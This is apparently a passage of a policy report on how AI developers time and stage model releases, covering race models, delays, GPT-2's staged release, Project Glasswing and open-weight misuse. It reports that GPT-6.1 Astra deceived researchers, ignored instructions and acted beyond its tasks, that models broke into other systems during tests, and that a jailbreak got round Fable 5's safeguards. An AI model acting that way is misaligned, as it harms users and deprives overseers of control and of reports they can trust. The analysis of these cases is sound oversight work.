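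In a third version, each team knows only its own capability, and weak teams compensate by taking risks. The table shows results from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for all three versions with µ = 2. At this value, the best possible team gains twice as much from its capability as any team can gain by dropping all precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if all capabilities are public |
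|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more information both generally increase the risk here, and the effect of information surprised the researchers. But extra teams make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than the speed gained by cutting precautions. At µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the strongest of five is rarely weak. Public information can also be safer than private information if enmity and the importance of capability are both low.

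These results depend on a few strong assumptions. The model has a single prize, and only the winner's precautions matter. Companies that sell language models compete again with every release, and one that comes second this month can lead the next, so they have less reason to risk everything on one launch. The model also assumes that every team suffers fully from a disaster it causes, whereas real companies bear only part of the harm, which gives them a further reason to cut precautions.

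The model also assumes that safety only slows a team down. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, a commenter objected that developers may need some safety to make a system work. A customer has little use for an agent that ignores instructions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues that careful companies also attract staff and customers, which forces others to copy them. His evidence is his own experience of hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and says those employers then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top", but accepts that commercial pressure in the other direction is very real.

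Developers can learn from public test scores how close their rivals are in capability, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model this knowledge makes them less careful. Proof that a rival is testing thoroughly could instead let developers agree to slow down together. Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy makes such agreements harder, but their model doesn't include developers checking each other's precautions.

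### From ChatGPT to GPT-4

Anthropic had a working chatbot, an early version of Claude, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but it did not release Claude until March 2023. According to NDTV, Amodei later said that an earlier launch could have pushed other companies to rush out models without proper safety checks, and that Anthropic lost its lead in the market by waiting.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board, discussed this choice in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper for the Georgetown University research centre CSET. They treated it as a costly signal, an action that makes a promise believable because the sender loses something by taking it. They argued that Anthropic had shown it was serious about safety by giving up future revenue, and contrasted this with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to cause.

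Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot is a rare case of a company giving up sales to prevent a harm that would have fallen mostly on others. It probably did little to slow competition, since ChatGPT started a race within months. Rivals could also respond to Anthropic's restraint only if they knew about it, and knowing that Anthropic had a good chatbot might have made them hurry. Some commentators suspect that OpenAI hurried for this reason, but they have no firm evidence.

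Google had also held back its chatbot LaMDA. In December 2022 Jeff Dean, then head of its AI research, told staff that the company had to be more cautious than a start-up because it had more reputation to lose. ChatGPT gave Google much more to lose by waiting, although it did not make LaMDA any more accurate. Google's management declared a "code red" that month and announced a chatbot called Bard on 6 February 2023. An advertisement showed Bard making a false claim about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March anyway. Bloomberg reported in April that some employees had advised against the launch and that a manager had overruled their risk evaluation, though she disputed that account.

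OpenAI took longer to release its next model, even though it had started the race. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, then spent about seven months on testing and further training before releasing it on 14 March 2023. In the system card, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI gave "acceleration risk" as one reason for the wait. This is the risk that a launch could set off a race in which developers lower their safety standards and powerful systems arrive sooner. OpenAI had asked expert forecasters how to reduce this risk, and they predicted that delaying the launch by a further six months and publicizing it less would help.

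OpenAI didn't wait those six months. Most of the harm from a faster race would have fallen on others, so a company following its own interests would give it little weight. OpenAI had lost fairly little by waiting the first seven months, because no rival offered a model as good as GPT-4 and ChatGPT was already attracting users. It also hadn't held the model back completely, since Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in February, five weeks before the official release.

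### Shorter tests in 2024 and 2025

If a rival's launch brings a release forward, the developer has to save time somewhere. *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative*, a discussion on LessWrong, considers a company that launches three months early. The company can hardly cut training, because its model has to beat the rival's, so it is more likely to shorten safety tests or user trials.

Press reports suggest that OpenAI has shortened its safety testing. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date, and had planned the launch party before it had the results. OpenAI admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers who once had months to examine a model now had days. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that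 testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process faster.

Both reports rely largely on unnamed people. Automated tests can cover more in a day, but they cannot fully replace a longer testing period if people discover some capabilities only after weeks of trying.

Companies also set conditions for release in advance, but they can rewrite them. Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its safety level 4 by the time a model reached level 3. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company had not fully kept that promise when it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections in May 2025. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that a later version had changed how the levels work, and that it had defined which capabilities would require level 4.

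OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a review on LessWrong, objects that Anthropic's 2026 policy has no check that a model must pass before release and lets the company keep pace with rivals even if a release would be unsafe. As in the race model, such clauses make one company's precautions depend on those of its least careful competitor.

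### Government intervention in 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. Security agencies use classified tests to decide which models the order covers and to examine those models, mainly for their ability to attack computer systems. The government can also choose "trusted partners" to receive early access so they can protect critical infrastructure. The order does not require licences or tests or let the government veto a release, and developers still choose the release date, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*. If a company shares a model while still testing it, the government's review need not delay the launch.

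A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of the more capable Mythos 5 with additional safeguards for public use. The government soon learned that someone had found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that it said gave users Mythos-level capabilities. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* reported that CNN had identified the finder as Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. Anthropic called the jailbreaks simple and said that other public models had similar weaknesses.

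Around 12 June the Commerce Department placed Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models under export controls, which barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company then shut off both models for every customer. The department later let selected organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Access to Fable began to return on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to search its models for security risks and fix them, to tell the government about malicious use, and to help write standards for later models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

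The order gave the government no veto over releases, but ten days later the government stopped one by other means. As a result, the model's danger to others also hurt Anthropic. A company that expects the government to withdraw a poorly protected model has a reason to strengthen the safeguards before release. Companies learn less from this if they cannot predict which weaknesses will lead to a ban, and Anthropic's claim that its rivals' models had similar weaknesses suggests that they could not.

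On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. McNeal (2026) reports in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI said this process should not become the norm because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and people who defend computer systems. It accepted the limits as the quickest way to a general release, which it expected within weeks. By August, even free accounts had the smallest version. OpenAI had agreed voluntarily, but after the ban on Fable, a refusal might have led to a ban on GPT-5.6 too.

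### Legal duties at release

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on frontier models. These laws mostly require developers to assess risks and disclose information, and none requires permission before a release.

| Law | What it requires around a release | What the authorities can do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties since August 2025 | Developers of the most capable models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and notify the European Commission | Fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and order it to restrict or withdraw the model |
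| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and, no later than the release, a report on the model with a summary of its risk assessment | Seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar publication duties, and a report of serious incidents within 72 hours | Seek penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

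The EU presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also agree to send the Commission a report on the model's risks, normally before release.

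Of these laws, only the European one carries a penalty large enough, relative to company revenue, to change a release date by itself. Anthropic, for example, took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The American laws work mainly by making information public, which lets customers, courts and journalists hold a company to what it has published. New York's legislature first passed a stricter rule that would have banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law follows California's approach.

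### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

Several developers learned in 2026 that their models could do damage even before release. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that a model had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

In late September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of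 work it had done.

OpenAI's decision to cancel the model fits the company's interests fairly well. An agent that exceeds its instructions can harm the customer who pays for it, so OpenAI would have borne a large part of the damage. OpenAI also lost little by waiting, because it was already selling GPT-6 Astra and released GPT-6.1 Sol in place of the cancelled model. The case is therefore weak evidence that a company would hold back a model that worked well for its customers but endangered other people.

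OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks after the cancellation. Bloomberg reported that the company had also paused training its most capable systems in the meantime, and that it resumed only after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes better results on demanding tasks at lower cost.

A developer can train a model to pass the tests it failed without removing the cause of the failure, so a better score would not prove that the problem is fixed. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, made this point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. He wants evidence that the improvement holds in new situations, and independent oversight of how companies make release decisions. In the same collection, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found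 it odd that people debated the cancellation, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

### Anthropic's hold of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the general release of some frontier models until it could better detect and prevent misuse, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. The company had also moved the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, and may extend that delay if it is not satisfied by then. Smaller research projects continue. Anthropic will use the time to protect the model's weights against theft and to make the model behave more reliably as intended. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

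Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, and has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months. By those figures, Anthropic could lose its lead over an American rival by delaying six weeks, but the delay would use up at most a quarter of the lead over China.

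Anthropic had argued earlier that a laboratory that pauses alone falls behind without making the world much safer. It wanted a pause only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped together and could check on each other, according to an account by Fudan University. The November delays are much smaller than such a pause, but Anthropic did not make them depend on anyone else. It announced them less than two weeks after its listing, which had made it answerable to public shareholders as well. Amodei called the delays "costly", Scripps News reported.

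### Whether outsiders can check a delay

The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the company delayed anything. Outsiders never saw the original November schedule and will not see the training start. Anthropic alone decides when the security work is good enough. Meanwhile, it kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first call for a slowdown. The blog argues that talk of danger has repeatedly come around the time of a product launch or share sale, although its author admits he cannot prove anyone planned this.

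The best reply, from the blog itself, is that Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a recent decision to delay training a new model by more than a month, listing it among the risks to the business. A false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so the blog's author believes that Anthropic did postpone something. The prospectus also shows that the company made the decision before the listing and did not invent it for the essay. It does not show whether the training would otherwise have been ready to start in November.

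The market's reaction is only weak evidence that investors didn't expect the delay to cost much. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the shares that same day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay.

CSET's work on costly signals offers ways to make a delay more believable. A company can make a public commitment that it would be embarrassed to break, spend money up front that it cannot get back, or accept continuing costs, such as regular outside inspections. A delay announced afterwards, with no published start date and no fixed test for ending it, commits a company to very little. Moving more than 100 people to other work is a stronger signal, if someone can confirm it.

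Outside evaluators could compare the plans with what happened, but this helps the public only if they can publish what they find. The research organisation METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and Amodei says the company now has embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. METR's published report dealt with how fast AI research was speeding up instead of making that comparison. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

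Amodei wants a law so that people don't have to rely on voluntary delays. It would require independent tests and let regulators block a model's release or even its internal use, Mathur reported. A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress was much weaker. Under that draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to stop a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to a Politico report cited by Tech Trenches. The draft would also have overridden some state rules on disclosure and outside evaluation, whereas under the proposal in Amodei's essay, states could go further than federal law.

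## How staged release works and what it gains

A developer that worries about a model can release it in stages, giving some people access before others. Some people then benefit early, so less is lost than if everyone had to wait. How much safety the public gains depends on what the developer can observe at each stage and what defenders do with the time before wider release.

### Choosing the stages

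The developer first decides what will differ between the stages. It can release small versions of a model before large ones, admit vetted users before the public, or open most functions while withholding a few, such as help with breaking into computer systems. It then sets a condition for moving to the next stage, releases the first stage and monitors the results. If the results meet the condition, it widens access. Otherwise it repairs the model, waits or stops.

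| What differs between stages | What the developer can learn | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | How a skill or a fault grows with size, and whether anyone tries to misuse the small versions | Abilities that only the largest version has |
| Group of users | What experts can do with the full model | Rare harms, and misuse by people the developer would never have admitted |
| Functions | How the public uses everything else, and whether people get around the restriction | What the withheld functions would do in general use |

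Publishing the weights of a small version makes that stage irreversible, although the developer can still cancel the larger versions.

Releasing a model to a small group is unlikely to reveal rare harms. If something goes wrong for one user in N, the developer needs about 3 × N users for a 95% chance of seeing it once. In the earlier example, a dangerous reply reaches one ChatGPT user in 670,000 each week, so the developer would need about two million users to have that chance within a week. A few hundred partners would almost certainly miss it, although they might quickly discover that a model can break into a bank's computer systems.

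Stages also need to be long enough for research. Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years. A developer that has not set a condition for moving to the next stage may move on when a rival launches, before that research is finished.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could write coherent paragraphs, and the company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media with abuse. OpenAI built four versions and at first published only the smallest.

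| Date in 2019 | Version published | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A research paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions and a simple program for detecting them |
| August | 774 million | A first report on social impacts |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a better detector |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) described what OpenAI and four research partners learned in those nine months. The partners studied the larger versions before the public could. The standard contract barred them from passing the model on and required them to report to OpenAI every four weeks. They also had to submit any manuscript to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and OpenAI could block it on safety grounds. Such terms reduce the risk of a leak, but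 they let a company decide which findings about its own product are too dangerous to publish.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University tested whether readers believed GPT-2's texts. They had the model continue a real New York Times article and picked out the most readable results. Readers rated texts from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time and texts from the two larger versions around 75% of the time, statistically similar to real articles from the newspaper. In a second study, where a program chose the texts as a spammer's software would, going from 774 million parameters to 1.5 billion made less difference than going from 355 million to 774 million. Readers often noticed false details but explained them away because the story sounded plausible. By August, then, OpenAI had already released a version that could mislead readers almost as well as the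 largest one, so withholding the largest did little to protect them.

Automated detectors did better than human readers at first, but larger versions of GPT-2 were harder to detect. OpenAI's simple detector was right 88% of the time for the smallest version and 74% for the largest, where guessing would score 50%. A detector built on RoBERTa, a language model that analyses text but does not write it, reached about 95% on the largest version. That is still too low for policing a website. If 100 of 10,000 posts come from GPT-2 and the detector is right 95% of the time for both kinds of post, it will flag 95 posts by GPT-2 and 495 by people. About five out of six flagged posts would be by people.

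OpenAI also watched forums where people organise disinformation and abuse. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, but no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse. The people discussing misuse had little technical skill. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, another partner, showed that the danger was real by training GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing and getting text consistent with each ideology. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not see what governments and sophisticated criminals were doing, and it knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

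Meanwhile, students rebuilt GPT-2 on their own. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking with researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a similar model in August 2019, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI's restriction lasted nine months, but outsiders could download a comparable model after about six.

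Researchers disagreed about whether the caution was justified. The absence of visible misuse fits both the view that GPT-2 was never very dangerous and the view that the delay gave people time to prepare. The Brown model is evidence for the first view, at least for ordinary troublemakers, who could download it for about three months before November, yet OpenAI still saw almost no sign of misuse. But nobody knew in February how little misuse there would be, and the first small release was one of the few ways to find out.

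The publicity was itself a problem, because calling a model too dangerous to release makes it sound impressive, which serves the company, and alerts potential abusers to it. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the forum discussions of misuse to media attention after the first announcement. Those discussions had declined by mid-May.

Some researchers wanted an earlier release to help defenders detect generated text. Rowan Zellers and colleagues, who built a fake-news generator called Grover, argued that the best detector of such a model's text is the model itself, so defenders need access to it. OpenAI's results partly contradicted this, because RoBERTa detected GPT-2's text better than a GPT-2 model of the same size did. Defenders needed samples of the text more than they needed the generator, and OpenAI had published samples from all four versions in May.

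### Gated access and leaks

With GPT-3, OpenAI kept the weights private and controlled who could send requests. It opened the API to selected applicants in June 2020 and removed the waiting list in November 2021. Customers could initially do little more than send text and receive an answer. According to Solaiman, even without the weights, outsiders worked out the sizes of GPT-3 models by running standard tests through the API.

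A gate fails when someone gets hold of the weights, as happened with Stable Diffusion after only 12 days. The risk grows with the number of people who hold a copy. If each partner has a 0.5% chance of leaking the files during a stage (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.995ⁿ, where n is the number of partners

This comes to 22% with 50 partners and 63% with 200. A larger group of partners finds more problems and protects more organisations, but it also makes the stage less likely to last as long as planned. If partners only send requests to the developer's servers, a stolen password does less damage because the developer can cancel it.

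AI Sweden, a national research centre, initially restricted access to GPT-SW3, a family of models for Swedish, Norwegian, Danish and Icelandic. According to Ekgren, Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues' *GPT-SW3* (2023), staff checked each application by hand and gave the weights only to people and organisations in the Nordic language-technology community who wanted them for research. The restricted period lasted about six months and revealed "no significant flaws or adversarial effects". AI Sweden then published the weights under a licence that allows commercial use.

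That result is weak evidence about misuse, because the centre had admitted only researchers with an approved purpose. It is better evidence that the models had no glaring faults, but Ekgren and colleagues don't report how many people used them. If 100 people each tried a model and none met a serious fault, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Even so, the precaution did little harm, because the research groups most likely to want GPT-SW3 had it from the start.

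### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The largest staged release so far concerned software security. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something it should not, such as hand over passwords. The program's maintainers fix it with a patch, and users are safe from it once they install the patch. Anthropic (2026) reports that in February 2026 it began using an early snapshot of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for vulnerabilities in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

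Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos to the public because the model was so good at finding software flaws. On 7 April it published a 244-page safety report on the model, as the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts. Through Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair their software first. The programmer Willison (2026) supported the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

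Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026 reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. These are the partners' own counts, published by Anthropic, which sells the model, but Britain's AI Security Institute also found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

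Finding flaws turned out to be much easier than fixing them. Mozilla and Cloudflare employ people to repair their own code, but volunteers maintain much open-source software. Anthropic reports the flaws it finds in open-source software to the maintainers and keeps a public tally. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the latest.

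| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the number of open ones tripled. The tally misses some repairs because maintainers do not always announce them. In November, another 31,590 possible flaws were waiting for a person to check them. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic as early as May to send reports more slowly.

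Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck thinks the project has achieved much less than its launch promised. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports his analysis of Anthropic's public ledger of findings. Of 7,349 entries, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. Only 217 of the remaining 5,276 were marked "fixed", while Anthropic's dashboard showed about three times as many patches. An earlier VulnCheck analysis found a similar mismatch, with 421 patches on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger. By either the ledger's or the dashboard's count, maintainers have fixed only a small part of what Anthropic has reported.

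The quality of Anthropic's findings is also in dispute. Security firms checked 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% real. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports and had examined 34 by 6 November. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but minor. These results are compatible, because Anthropic sends many reports to maintainers without an outside check, and cURL may have few serious flaws left. Still, each false report takes time that Stenberg could have spent on a real one.

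Glasswing raises the same suspicion as GPT-2 did, that the company is seeking publicity, because describing a model as too dangerous to sell is good advertising for the models it does sell. Outsiders can check Anthropic's claims somewhat better than they could check those about GPT-2. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the details. When it later reveals the details, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that they haven't been altered. This proves that Anthropic had written down the finding when it published the hash, but not that the flaw was serious.

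### Who got access and what the wait cost

The partners Anthropic named at the launch were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). Anthropic chose them itself. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic and resell its models, while CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products and gained a tool that their smaller competitors could not buy. This gives the charge of favouritism some weight, even if Anthropic had good reasons for each choice.

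The main defence of starting with a few large partners is that a repair to Windows, a browser or Linux protects everyone who uses it, so these partners can cover billions of people. But Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the first group had not represented power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware well. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations from over 15 countries, and it estimated that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A test of that kind favours large organisations by design. A regional hospital with its own booking software would probably fail it, even though an attack could endanger its patients. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools.

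The restriction also blocked harmless uses, because Mythos Preview is a general model that can write, analyse and program. Anthropic lost sales as a result. Its second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, so a model that raised sales by 5% would have earned about $6.4 million a day, or $400 million in the nine weeks before Anthropic released a related model to the public. The actual loss may have been smaller, since very large models are expensive to run and few customers could have found an equally capable model elsewhere.

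That public model was Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June. Only a week earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release of such capabilities, and that it knew of no other developer that did. It had not said in either update how strong the safeguards would have to be or who would judge. A published test for whether they were strong enough might have prevented the dispute with the government over Fable's jailbreak.

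### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, limiting both who could use it and what they could do with it. The first organisations got access from 3 September 2026, and OpenAI planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users and API customers within days. The public version refuses advanced requests about attacking computer systems, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get those abilities in full. According to Business Today, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, also with restricted initial access.

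The public loses less when a developer withholds one function than when it withholds a whole model. An accountant can use Astra without missing anything but could not use Mythos Preview at all. But the safeguards have to distinguish defenders from attackers, and both may ask the same question about the same flaw. If the filter is too loose, attackers get through, and if it is too strict, defenders outside the trusted group lose a tool they need. Restricting access by user avoids this problem as long as the developer vets people well and nobody steals an account.

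### When a head start is long enough

A head start protects people only if defenders finish their work before attackers get a comparable capability:

time to find a flaw + time to check and report it + time to patch + time to install the patch < time until attackers have the capability

Attackers may get the same capabilities through a leak, a rival's model, an open model or a way around the safeguards, and defenders have until the first of these happens to protect their systems. Project Glasswing provides real figures for most of this timeline. Anthropic reported that maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. By convention, researchers then wait about 45 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the patch. Even if finding and reporting the flaw took no time, defenders would need about 59 days. Anthropic predicted in June that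 many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

| Event that could arm attackers | Days after Glasswing began | Last date to find a flaw and still finish in time |
|---|---|---|
| Public release of Fable 5, if its safeguards fail | 63 | 11 April 2026 |
| Rivals catch up, earliest forecast | 239 | 4 October 2026 |
| Rivals catch up, latest forecast | 421 | 4 April 2027 |

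If Fable's safeguards had failed completely on the first day, only flaws found in the first four days of the project would no longer have been dangerous. The forecasts for rivals allow far more time, but they may be too optimistic. OpenAI rated Astra as critically capable in cyberattacks on 1 September, only three months after Anthropic's prediction. OpenAI restricts those abilities, so attackers may not have gained them. A comparable open model would make them available to attackers, and open models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only a few months.

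The example also assumes that maintainers start on each flaw immediately, which the open-source figures contradict. Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers patched 532 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported, or 3.2 a day. At that pace, they would need until August 2030 to clear the 4,458 that were still open. To give users 45 days to install the patches before June 2027, they would have to work more than eight times as fast. Companies repairing their own code have worked much faster, patching over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with an older Claude model, or about 100 a day.

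Defenders may not have to fix every vulnerability. Of roughly 95,000 catalogued in 2026, only about 200 had appeared by November on the US government's list of those that attackers exploit, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). If maintainers can tell which flaws attackers are likely to exploit, they can do much more with a head start of a few months. But the share is low partly because attacks used to require so much skill and labour, and it could rise if they require less.

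Repairs can help attackers, because a patch shows where the flaw was. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reported that Google had found at least one criminal operation that no longer needs a human to turn a new patch into a working attack. Anyone who waits 45 days to install a patch is then exposed for most of that time. Keeping a flaw secret doesn't work for long either. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have several times seen a second researcher independently discover a flaw that AI tools had already found. They now publish fixes more often instead of saving them up.

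### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner described the general form of this problem in a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*. The first developer to reach a dangerous capability usually spends a lot of money on it. The cost then falls, and eventually almost anyone can afford it. Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She argues that governments should use this time to prepare, because stopping the spread for good would require ever more intrusive control over computers and research.

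For Mythos Preview, the buffer began in February 2026 at the latest. It will last 10 to 16 months if rivals catch up when Anthropic expects and release their models without strong safeguards. Staged release can't extend the buffer, because rivals decide when it ends, but Anthropic could decide how much of it defenders would get. A general release without safeguards in April would have ended the buffer immediately, while keeping the model secret would have left the partners unprepared. Glasswing gave the first 50 partners 8 to 14 months. An electricity company admitted in June had about two months less, and organizations still outside Glasswing have had only the warning and weaker tools.

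A warning is useful if people act on it. Oracle, which makes business software, moved from quarterly to monthly security updates in the spring, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). Microsoft fixed over 5,100 vulnerabilities between January and November, after averaging around 100 a month in 2025. AI tools from several developers contributed to such increases, so Glasswing accounts for only part of them. Customers also have more patches to test and install. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, now lets some customers install patches written by AI agents before its engineers have finished testing them. This fixes vulnerabilities sooner, but a faulty patch can crash a system that hadn't been attacked.

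## How free access and open weights affect misuse

A staged release usually ends with a model that anyone can use, and sometimes one that anyone can download. Some people will want to use it for fraud, harassment or attacks on computer systems. What the developer can do to stop them depends on what an account costs and whether the model still runs on the developer's own servers.

### Accounts, bans and downloads

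A developer that detects misuse can close the account. If the account was free, the user can open another within minutes. Replacing a paid account costs money and gives the developer payment details, which it can compare with those of customers it has banned. If the developer also checks identity documents, a banned person needs someone else's documents to open a new account.

The effect of price depends on how many answers a misuser needs. Suppose a developer's software catches one harmful request in 20 and closes the account each time (the figures in this example are invented). A fraudster who wants 10,000 messages will lose about 500 accounts. If opening a free account takes effort worth 50 cents, replacing them takes effort worth $250. If each account costs $20, replacing them costs $10,000. Someone who needs a single dangerous answer has a 95% chance of getting it from the first account,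 which costs at most $20. Charging for access therefore deters fraud much more than it deters misuse that requires only a few good answers. It would also shut out most of the billion people who use ChatGPT for free.

Bans do not work against someone who has downloaded the weights, because the developer no longer sees the requests. Companies that rent out computers for running open models know which models their customers use, so some monitoring is possible there, but not on private machines. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, found that safeguards hardly interfered when the institute had two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, carry out simulated attacks. A long attack run cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro,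 though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

For the same reason, there is more evidence about misuse of closed models than of open ones. The developer of a closed model can count the accounts it bans, but misuse of a downloaded model becomes known only if a victim or an investigator finds traces of it. A company that reports many bans may be monitoring closely rather than seeing more misuse, and a lack of reports about an open model is weak evidence that people use it harmlessly.

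### Marginal risk

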